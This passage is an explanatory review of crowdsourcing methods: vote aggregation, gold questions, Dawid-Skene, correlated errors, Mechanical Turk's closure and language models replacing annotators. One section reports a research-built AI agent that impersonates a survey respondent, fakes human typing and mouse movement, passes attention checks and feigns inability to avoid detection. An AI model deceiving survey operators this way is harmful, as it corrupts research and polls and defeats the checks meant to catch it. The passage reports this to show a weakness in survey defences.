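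The crowd made Chorus flexible but also slow and expensive. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) gradually let software do some of the work while people still approved the automatic replies. Chatbots joined the conversation as extra participants and proposed messages for the workers to vote on. One of them searched old conversations for the user message most like the new one, then proposed a reply that workers had approved for that earlier message.

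Evorus could also vote for a worker's proposed reply, using a program trained on past votes. It did so when the program's confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers chose by weighing the bonus saved by a correct vote against the harm of sending a poor reply.

In the first trial, with 34 users and 113 conversations, automatic replies made up 12.44% of the messages Evorus sent. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2020) reports an average of 1.93 automatic messages and 13.58 worker messages per conversation. People cast 13.81% fewer votes per message than in a period without automation, and the average cost of a message fell from 21.1 cents to 14.2 cents.

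The saving per conversation was smaller than that drop of a third suggests. Workers had sent 12.98 messages per conversation without automation, so the bots added messages without reducing the number workers sent. Multiplying the averages gives a cost of about $2.20 per conversation instead of $2.74, a saving of a fifth. The bot with the highest acceptance rate ignored the conversation and picked a stock phrase at random, such as a request for more details.

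Huang and colleagues concluded that the automatic replies did not make conversations worse. Outside raters found conversations with and without them about equally satisfying, but scored those with automatic replies lower for clarity (3.74 out of 5, against 4.04) and responsiveness (3.52, against 3.88).

A second trial added a method for choosing between bots. Evorus ranked each bot by how often workers had accepted its replies and how closely the new message resembled messages the bot had answered well. It called the top-ranked bot and another at random, to keep learning about the rest. Automatic replies made up 13.25% of messages, even though each now needed two human votes. The ranking worked best for subjects such as restaurants or the weather. Huang points out that it was poorly suited to social conversation or negotiation, which can come up under any topic. More than 420 people had used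 Chorus by the time the deployment ended in 2018.

### Live help today

A language model can now describe a photograph or suggest a present within seconds, with no pool of workers on call. People still help live when a user wants someone to look at something or when software gets stuck. Remote staff assist driverless cars, for example, and Be My Eyes connects a blind person by video to a sighted volunteer. Be My Eyes has offered AI descriptions of photographs since 2023, but a user who doubts a description can still call a person.

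Video allows the back-and-forth that some VizWiz users wanted. A volunteer can ask the caller to turn a tin round or move it into the light, instead of replying two minutes later that the picture is too dark. Since nobody pays volunteers to be available, the service can have far more of them on call than it needs, so it is very unlikely to run out. Most services can't count on that many volunteers, and Huang and colleagues judged them impractical for more general help like Chorus's.

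## How can a system get right answers from unreliable people?

A fast crowd can still be wrong. VizWiz left users to choose between conflicting answers, as with the oven dial, but most systems use an aggregation rule, which automatically turns several people's answers into one.

### Counting votes

The simplest rule is to go with the majority. Suppose that a program needs to know whether a photograph shows a dog, and that each worker is right 70% of the time. If five workers answer independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

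10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

If five workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such workers, it is right about 98% of the time. How much the extra votes help depends on how accurate the individual workers are.

| Accuracy of each worker | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes |
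|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that they err independently and are all equally likely to choose correctly. If that chance is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If the chance is below one half, adding voters makes the jury less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person. When voters differ in ability, the result for a very large group depends on whether their average chance is above or below one half. If confusing instructions lead 60% of workers to the wrong answer, a requester can't fix the problem by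 hiring more workers.

The best member of a small group may be more accurate than the group's majority vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) calculated in *Get Another Label?* that if three workers are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right only 80% of the time. The requester would do better to ask only the third worker, but it is hard to know which worker that is.

Real workers did well in an early test by Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008), *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. All 7,000 ratings cost $2. The researchers checked how closely the ratings followed those of a panel of experts. One worker did worse than one expert, but on average the combined ratings of four workers did as well as one expert's. Anger, disgust and sadness took only two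 workers, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

The comparison favours the crowd a little, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and the single expert's answers were not averaged. In a yes-or-no task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such pairs.

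### Weighting votes with gold questions

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a guesser equally. To tell them apart, a requester can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, and record how often each worker gets them right. The program can then weight each worker's vote by log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the worker's accuracy. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. One 90% worker therefore outvotes two 70% workers. Anyone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

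Snow and colleagues used a version of this rule with separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. However, they estimated each worker's error rates using the correct answers to 95% of the questions. A requester who already had that many answers would hardly need a crowd, and one with only a few gold questions should expect a smaller gain.

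A few gold questions, whose answers are already known, give only a rough measure of a worker's accuracy. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, and so of appearing to be at least 70% accurate. With twenty questions, the chance of scoring at least 70% by guessing falls to 6%. But each gold question costs as much as an ordinary one and produces no new answer. An entrance test needs fewer gold questions, but *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) points out that workers may stop trying once they have passed.

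The known answers can also be wrong. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers chose the meaning of "president" in a sentence about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The experts had labeled it "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. A requester who used that sentence as a gold question would have marked those nine correct answers wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

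Often nobody has the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) dealt with this problem in medical records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. If the true answers were available, one could count each observer's errors. If the error rates were available, one could weight the observers and work out the answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

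1. Treat the current answers as true, and estimate how often each worker says "yes" when the answer is yes and how often when it is no. Estimate the overall share of yes answers too.
2. Use those rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.

The program repeats the steps until the numbers barely change. The second step uses Bayes' rule. The probability that the answer is yes is proportional to the overall share of yes answers multiplied by each worker's chance of voting as they did if the answer were yes.

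For example, suppose that three workers look at ten photographs and say whether each one shows a dog.

| Photographs | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority | Chance of a dog after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | no | yes | no | no | 0% |
| 7 to 9 | no | no | yes | no | 0% |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes | 40% |

The program first accepts the majority answers, according to which four photographs show dogs and six don't. Ana said yes to three of the four and none of the six. Ben and Cara each said yes to all four, but also to three of the six.

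In the second step, the program compares two explanations for the votes on photograph 10. If there is a dog, Ana missed it and the other two were right, which gives 0.4 × ¼ × 1 × 1 = 0.10. If there is no dog, Ana was right and the other two both made a mistake each makes half the time, which gives 0.6 × 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The chance of a dog is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15), or 40%, so the answer changes to no even though two of the three workers said yes. In the next round, the program gives "dog" a weight of 0.4 for this photograph when it recalculates the error rates. The chance falls to 17% after that round and 7% after a third.

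The method gives little weight to Ben's "yes" because he says it so readily, but it treats his "no" as strong evidence because he said yes to every photograph that seemed to contain a dog. A single accuracy score would not show this difference. The rates of 0% and 100% come from having so few photographs, and programs usually add a small number to the counts behind each rate so that no worker looks infallible.

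How much the Dawid-Skene method improves on majority voting depends on the workers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two on simulated votes, with three to seven votes per product name. Dawid-Skene did better by six to seven percentage points. Its advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when the simulation left out adversarial workers. It rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when workers missed correct matches more often than they reported false ones, the kind of lopsided error the method can detect. All the simulated workers erred independently, as the method assumes.

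Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in their abstract, but Karger and colleagues warn that its results depend heavily on the initial guess. Gold questions can make that guess more reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on sound and video, kept the answers to its gold questions fixed throughout and used them to set each worker's initial error rates. The program then estimated the remaining answers as usual.

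### Where to spend the next vote

Buying the same number of votes for every question wastes money on the easy ones, but buying extra votes only where workers disagree can also work badly. In simulations by Sheng and colleagues, a program that always chose the questions with the most evenly split votes improved the labels at first, then fell behind one that spread its votes equally. The first program kept buying votes for a small set of questions and never returned to those where the first three workers had all made the same mistake.

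The split is a poor measure of doubt because it leaves out the number of votes. If workers are right 60% of the time, a question with 600 votes for yes and 400 for no almost certainly has the answer yes. A unanimous vote of three is less certain. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that the current majority is wrong, starting from the assumption that any level of support for "yes" is equally likely. This probability is 31% after a vote of two to one, 6% after three to none and practically zero after 600 to 400. The program buys its next votes on the questions where this probability is highest.

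The test used 12 datasets and simulated workers who were right 60% of the time. A model trained on the resulting labels had an average accuracy of 73.7% when every question received the same number of votes, 76.4% when the program used the new measure, and 79.5% when the program also took into account the model's uncertainty about each example.

Karger and colleagues asked how many votes a requester needs at a minimum. In their mathematical model, each worker does one batch of yes-or-no questions and never returns. They measured the crowd's quality as

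q = the average of (2p − 1)²,

where p is a worker's accuracy. If everyone guesses, q is 0. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.3. To bring the error rate down to ε, even the best possible method needs a number of votes per question that grows as (1/q) log(1/ε). Majority voting can need a number that grows as (1/q²) log(1/ε). If q halves, the best method therefore costs about twice as much, while majority voting can cost four times as much.

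Majority voting ignores differences in workers' reliability. In the crowd where 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, the majority of eleven votes is wrong about 15% of the time. A requester who knew which workers were reliable would copy one of them and have to guess only if all eleven were guessers, so the error rate would be about 1%. Karger and colleagues' algorithm is designed to approach that ideal by giving more weight to workers who agree with trusted workers on other questions. They proved that it needs only a fixed multiple of the minimum number of votes, but the multiple is large. For this crowd and a 1% error rate, their guarantee requires about 565 votes per question, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of votes needed grows than for setting a budget.

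In practice the algorithm needs far fewer votes. When 28 Mechanical Turk workers answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third, the algorithm began to beat majority voting at around eight votes per question. With too few votes, or too few questions per worker, it had too little evidence about who was reliable and did no better than majority voting.

Karger and colleagues also proved that choosing questions as the answers arrive cannot improve the rate at which costs grow. It can still save a fixed proportion of the votes, so the proof is compatible with Sheng and colleagues' gains. The proof also assumes that all questions are equally hard, an assumption Khetan and Oh (2016) dropped in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*. If half the questions are clear, and on the other half even a perfect worker would give the standard answer only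 three times in four, their formulas imply that a fixed plan needs roughly 1.6 times as many votes as one that sends more workers to the hard questions. Adaptive schemes can save more if a requester can also recognize good workers and hire them again, which is why Karger and colleagues recommend a reliable reputation system.

### When workers make the same mistakes

These methods assume that workers err independently, but many workers make the same mistake when a photograph is misleading or an instruction is ambiguous. Workers may also look up the answer on the same website or secretly ask the same language model. Extra votes improve accuracy much less when errors are correlated in these ways.

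To see by how much, score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Votes bought | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
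|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 25 votes are worth about 4.3 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above five. Ten votes at a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than five. A requester may therefore gain more from recruiting people with different backgrounds, or from showing them different photographs of the same thing, than from buying more votes.

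This formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. Suppose that workers are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the photographs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which show wolves that look like dogs. Their overall accuracy is 70% and the correlation is about 0.19. The majority of 25 workers is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and more votes don't help, because most workers get the wolves wrong. If workers are instead right 95% of the time on three-eighths of the photographs and 55% of the time on the others, their overall accuracy is still 70%, the correlation is 0.18, and the majority of 25 is right about 81% of the time. But with enough votes, this crowd would get nearly every photograph right, because more than half of the workers get each one right.

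The wolves also illustrate an objection to the jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that its two main premises, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. The workers are competent across all the photographs, but their errors are not independent. Restricting the set to the wolf photographs may make the errors independent, but the workers are not competent on those. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups rests on unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

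Correlated errors can also make the Dawid-Skene method give wrong results. If Ben and Cara had both said yes to photographs 4 to 9, they would have been in the majority, and the program would have rated them as accurate and Ana as careless. The votes alone don't show whether two workers agree because they are both right or because they share a bad habit.

### Majority voting and its rivals today

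Several recent methods build on Dawid and Skene's. One, GLAD, also estimates how hard each question is, so that a mistake on an easy question counts more against a worker. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's formula for the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the worker's ability and β is higher for easier questions. Another method, CrowdFM, is a neural network trained on artificial crowds.

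More sophisticated methods don't always give better answers than majority voting. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting, citing earlier studies in which it beat both Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. A method that estimates several error rates for each person can mistake chance patterns for real ones. Majority voting avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate error rates.

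A test with AI agents in place of people gives an idea of how much shared errors matter. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) compared aggregation methods on four sets of test questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, majority voting was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene did significantly worse. Methods that corrected for agents making the same mistakes reached between 71.3% and 75.1%. On a science test where almost every agent was right, all the methods scored about 97%. Using known answers to find the best single agent and ignoring the others was the most accurate approach on all four tests, and it scored 82.3% on MMLU. People in a crowd may be less alike than these agents, but the result supports spending part of a budget on gold questions.

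An aggregation rule can also pick the right answer but assign it too much or too little confidence. This matters if a program uses that confidence to decide whether to act or buy another vote. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) examined 39 human-labelled datasets. Majority voting tended to be underconfident, while Dawid-Skene and other model-based methods tended to be overconfident.

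The share of votes can understate how likely an answer is to be right. If seven of ten workers say yes, the vote share suggests 70% confidence. But if each worker is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the chance that the answer is yes is about 97%. Dawid-Skene's overconfidence probably comes partly from correlated errors, because the method counts each repetition of a shared mistake as independent evidence.

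Singer and colleagues' remedy is to average the confidence levels from both kinds of method and then rescale them using some questions with known answers. For majority voting, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Rescaling alone cut it only to 10.6.

### Questions with no single right answer

All of these methods assume that a correct answer exists. Khetan and Oh define it as the answer most of the crowd would give if everyone were asked. That definition is reasonable for labeling a blurred photograph, where people who disagree would probably change their minds if they saw a sharper one. It is less reasonable for judging whether a joke is insulting, because every minority opinion would count as a mistake.

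Suppose 100 people judge a joke about a minority group, and 20 of them belong to it. Eighteen of those 20 find the joke insulting, as do eight of the other 80. The majority vote is 74 to 26 that the joke is not insulting. That result hides the most useful finding, that 90% of the people the joke is about found it insulting, compared with 10% of everyone else. A requester who buys only five votes may not get any from the group.

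The Dawid-Skene method can make this worse. If members of the group keep disagreeing with the majority, the method rates them as unreliable and gives their votes less weight, including on questions where the rest of the crowd is divided. Gold questions have the same effect if the "known" answers are based on the requester's own opinions.

Such disagreement is common in the labels that developers use to train content filters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labelling as a form of measurement, cites a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues on how annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic. It also cites work on separating annotators' errors from differences of opinion. One simple way to start separating them is to ask the same people again, since a careless mistake is less likely to recur than a considered opinion.

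A requester can also keep the whole distribution of answers. Sheng and colleagues trained models on every label a question had received, weighted by its share of the votes. When workers were right 60% of the time, these models did at least as well as models trained on majority answers, and usually better. At 80% accuracy the advantage disappeared. All the disagreements in their simulation were errors, so the experiment measures only how well the extra information helps a model cope with noise. When workers have real differences of opinion, the distribution is worth keeping even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because it may be the answer the requester needs.

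If a program has to make a single decision, such as whether to hide a joke, someone must choose how much each group's view counts. A majority vote gives everyone equal weight. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

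## Have language models made the crowd unnecessary?

Researchers designed the methods described so far when software could not shorten a paragraph or describe a photograph. Language models now do both, along with most of the other microtasks that requesters used to send to a crowd. They have largely replaced crowds for labelling text, because they are usually at least as accurate and far cheaper. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in September 2026, but the closure is weaker evidence that models have replaced crowds than it seems, and some kinds of work still need people.

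### How Mechanical Turk closed

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 but let existing ones continue, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported. News of the full closure came on 25 August. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that Amazon at first showed its announcement to only a fraction of workers and requesters, and that most workers heard about it from one another. An email followed two days later. The market closed on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters then had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, and any work they had not reviewed by then counted as approved.

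The closure notice on the *Amazon Mechanical Turk* home page cited "an assessment" of Amazon's services, but the company did not say what the assessment had found. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the worker-run group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. She said Amazon had put less into improving it while rivals arrived, and many workers had moved elsewhere. Some insurance and travel companies still depended on it, she added, and were rushing to replace it. According to In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the competitors that gained. Kauffman, another Turkopticon organiser, accuses technology companies of building businesses on exploited workers and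 then abandoning them. People who had relied on the income for years got about a month's notice. Kauffman's larger concern is who is responsible for them, since the United States has no comprehensive federal framework to protect data workers.

If Pawloski is right, part of the work went to other platforms, where people still do it. The closure can't show how much went to models instead.

The AWS service SageMaker Ground Truth helps companies produce labelled training data, and another, Amazon Augmented AI, sends a model's less certain predictions to people for review. Mechanical Turk's closure ended only the option of using its workers for these two services, although Amazon's closure page states that the closure "also applies" to both. Both services closed to new customers on 30 July, but existing customers can still use them with their own staff or a vendor's, according to AWS's *Training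 data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* and *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Only a third service, Ground Truth Plus, ended outright, on 30 June, according to a table by the cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026).

### Are models better at labelling?

The best-known early comparison is *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023), by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli. ChatGPT sorted tweets and news articles by relevance, topic and similar categories. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

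Critics replied that such studies judged individual workers and skipped the quality controls that a careful requester would use. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) therefore compared GPT-4 with a carefully managed crowd. The researchers had 415 workers label 3,177 passages from scholarly articles and tried eight rules for combining their labels. The best rule reached 81.5% accuracy, against 83.6% for GPT-4. With good quality control and forty people labelling each passage, the crowd seems to have come nearly level with GPT-4, but the tasks differed from those in the 2023 study, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

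Newer models have moved further ahead. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 model configurations decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular individual. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the human majority vote and an average of 78.5% for the better half of the human annotators. One person scored 95.7%, but each person labelled only 48 comments, so the lead over Kimi K3 amounts to less than one answer.

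Hartmann left out comments whose meaning was impossible to settle. Such cases matter because much of the disagreement between a model and a person may come from ambiguity in the text rather than a mistake by either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examined this using one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per concept. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, all PhD students, applied the same written rules.

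Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less often. All the annotators tended to disagree on the same texts, and when Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models. They conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer even attentive human coders to models.

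This design measures agreement with three people of similar training, who could make the same misreadings as the models. Nakamura and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Halterman and Keith in which models struggled to follow a researcher's own rules for defining a complex concept. A requester with an unusual definition still has to check that the model is using it. But this doesn't justify going back to the crowd, because crowd workers had the same rules as the models and followed them less closely.

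### What a label costs

Recent prices for labelling vary more between models than between people.

| Task | Who does it | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in TikTok comments | Prolific workers, one label | $0.083 |
| Hate speech in TikTok comments | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | Crowd, three labels | about $0.55 |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | GPT-5.2 Pro | about $0.36 |
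| Sentiment towards particular aspects | Model on rented or owned hardware | at most $0.0025 |
| Meaning of "they" | Crowd | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable item |

The hate speech figures come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), the sentiment figures from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), and the last row from Hartmann. At the hate speech prices, $100 buys about 1,200 labels from people or about 93,000 from the model. The two figures in the last row differ because a requester also pays for answers that turn out to be useless.

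A large model can cost nearly as much as a crowd. The sentiment estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro assumes about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) per item, a generous allowance for a short text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label, a 14,000-fold range. It concludes that researchers should use the cheapest model that does the job well enough, and that manual work would have been less efficient on every task tested and only marginally more accurate on some.

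A program can also combine a cheap model with an expensive one. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a small model called Jev labelled each text first. If its confidence was below 80%, the program passed the text to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the median task, the combination had a macro-F1 score of 0.674, against 0.678 for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

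Augmented AI used the same arrangement with people instead of Gemini. When software could not read the handwriting on a mortgage form, for instance, a person looked at it. A second model can now handle many of those referrals, which removes one of the most natural uses for a crowd. But the scores are well short of 1, so a requester who needs reliable labels in social science can't assume that the larger model has labeled the hard cases correctly.

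Somebody therefore still has to check the labels, but checking takes far fewer people than labelling. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand, use it to refine the labelling rules, and then have several models label everything. People need to read only the texts on which the models disagree. Hartmann's human annotators were useful in a similar way, because the reasons they gave in disputed cases exposed inconsistencies in the categories. This checking requires someone who understands the study. Snow and colleagues found in 2008 that a few crowd workers could replace an expert at a fraction of the price, and models are now used for that work instead.

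### Rebuilding the old workflows

Labelling is the simplest kind of crowd work. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether models could also replace workers in earlier, more complex workflows. Students rebuilt published workflows with language models as a course assignment.

Models could do some of the steps but not others. Success depended on the skill a step required, how the student presented it to the model, and how well the student understood what models can do. Models and people also reacted differently to the same instructions, so wording a designer had refined on a crowd did not necessarily work on a model. Wu and colleagues suggested that models complete part of a workflow and leave the rest to people.

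Unlike those 2023 models, today's can shorten a whole paragraph well in a single request. This makes much of Find-Fix-Verify unnecessary, since its separate stages existed to limit errors by lazy and over-eager workers. Copying the workflow exactly can even mislead a designer. Soylent used five people for each rewrite because five independent workers would rarely all fail. Five requests to one model are not independent, so if one response misinterprets the passage, the others probably will too.

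### Workers who handed the task to a model

While requesters were comparing crowds with models, some crowd workers were already using models to do their tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They ran the task around 1 June 2023 and chose it because it is tedious for a person and easy for a model.

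To detect machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time in testing. They then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It marked 21 (46%) as synthetic with the usual cut-off, a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. Because the sample is small, the confidence intervals for the two estimates together range from 20% to 61%.

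The workers' keystroke records support the classifier's results. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and at the stricter cut-off the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. Among the pasted summaries, those that shared little wording with the original abstract were the most likely to be labelled synthetic, which suggests that the workers had pasted in a model's output.

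The 46% figure from Veselovsky and colleagues was the higher of two estimates for one task that suited models unusually well. They inferred the use of models from the text and did not survey workers. News reports of the closure treated the figure as a finding about the whole platform. The Next Web, for example, wrote that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI to complete their tasks.

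Workers used language models on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, as well as on Mechanical Turk. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used a model. They then divided another 720 people among nine versions of the task. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when they explicitly told workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that its text could not be copied. Of 31 workers who had left clear signs of using a model, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

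Synthetic summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, against 31.2% for human ones. People who were directly asked not to use models wrote summaries that kept fewer keywords, even when they complied. A requester who only wants good summaries might therefore welcome workers who use models, though it would be cheaper to go straight to the model. But model use makes the data worthless to a requester studying how people summarise.

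### Five workers, one answer

The synthetic summaries also resembled one another more than the human ones did, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1%. This similarity weakens every method that relies on comparing several people's answers.

For example, suppose that five workers answer a yes-or-no question and that each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose that three of them submit the answer given by the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. Those three always agree, so they form the majority whatever the other two answer. The requester has paid five workers but always gets the model's answer, which is right only 80% of the time.

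The usual safeguards don't reveal this. The three workers do as well on gold questions as anyone else, and the Dawid-Skene method will rate them highly because their answers form the consensus. The correlation between their votes is 1, so under the correlated-errors formula the three votes provide only as much information as one.

Workers who consult different models do better only to the extent that those models make different mistakes. A more capable model also raises the accuracy of the whole group, so a requester may not notice a problem until the task includes a kind of question the model gets wrong. Nearly all the workers then get it wrong too, and their answers appear to agree strongly.

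The damage is worst when a requester hires people to check a model. If the workers consult that model, they will confirm its answers, and the test will show high accuracy even if the model is often wrong. A researcher who wants an independent standard needs to know how the annotators arrived at their answers, which is hard to find out in an anonymous market.

### Surveys that software can answer

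An AI agent can complete a survey by itself, without a worker to paste in a chatbot's answers. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one for *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). It takes on an invented person's age, education and politics, and answers every question in keeping with them. It also imitates a person's reading time, mouse movements and typing, including making and correcting typos.

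Researchers have long used attention checks to remove careless survey respondents. A typical check asks the reader to choose a particular option, much as a gold question tests a worker. Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of these checks in 6,000 trials. When a survey instead set a task that is easy for a model and almost impossible for a person, the agent generally avoided detection by pretending to be unable to do it.

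Completing a survey with an agent cost about five cents. Anyone who can enter a survey that pays a dollar therefore has a reason to send agents, and someone who wants to change the result can do so cheaply. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

These experiments show what an agent can do, but they don't measure how many agents are already in survey panels. A dishonest operator would also have to get past a platform's sign-up checks. Still, the hurdles that worked on Prolific in 2023 offer little protection now. Veselovsky and colleagues had already observed that new tools could read images and call a model without copying and pasting. Questions can't reliably exclude a program that understands them as well as a person does, so a platform has to verify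 who is answering, for instance by checking identity documents or inviting people at a known postal address. Even then, a person with a verified account may let an agent answer for them.

### What requesters still need people for

The companies that build language models are among the largest buyers of human work. The Decoder reports that they tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts to handle difficult cases and judge quality. A lawyer might write a problem that the current model cannot solve, then explain what a good answer would contain. The company is still recruiting strangers to do parts of a job, but it selects them for what they know, and they would not work for a few cents a task.

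Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had made more than $1 billion in revenue the previous year. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test models, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025. It was then paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each, so most of them can't have been working full days at professional rates. The demand for human work changes as models improve. Companies no longer need many people to tag clouds in photographs, as Pawloski did in 2008, and a task that needs a lawyer today may not need one next year.

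Other jobs require a body or a legal identity. Someone has to visit a shop to check whether a product is on its shelves, and some documents need the signature of a person who can be legally bound by them. In some new markets, AI agents hire people for physical tasks.

Crowds are most clearly still needed for questions about what people themselves think. A model can only predict, for example, how many members of a minority find a joke insulting. The prediction may be good, especially on subjects that surveys have covered many times, but checking it on a new subject requires asking real people. The sameness of model-written answers is a particular drawback for such questions. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that it may erase the unusual behaviour and opinions that researchers often most want to find.

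For such questions, a person's answer is valuable because it is their own, even if a model could have written a better one. Mechanical Turk sold answers cheaply by keeping workers anonymous and asking little about how they worked. A survey company spends more on each response if it has to confirm that a real person answered without using a model.

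## When do people and models together do better than either?

On questions with a right answer, people are worth paying only if they make the result more accurate than the model's answer alone. A hybrid collective uses a rule to combine separate answers from people and models. It can be more accurate than the model even when every person in it is less accurate than the model, as long as people correctly answer some of the questions the model gets wrong.

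### Mistakes on different questions

Suppose that a model and a person answer the same ten yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right |
| 5 to 7 | right | wrong |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

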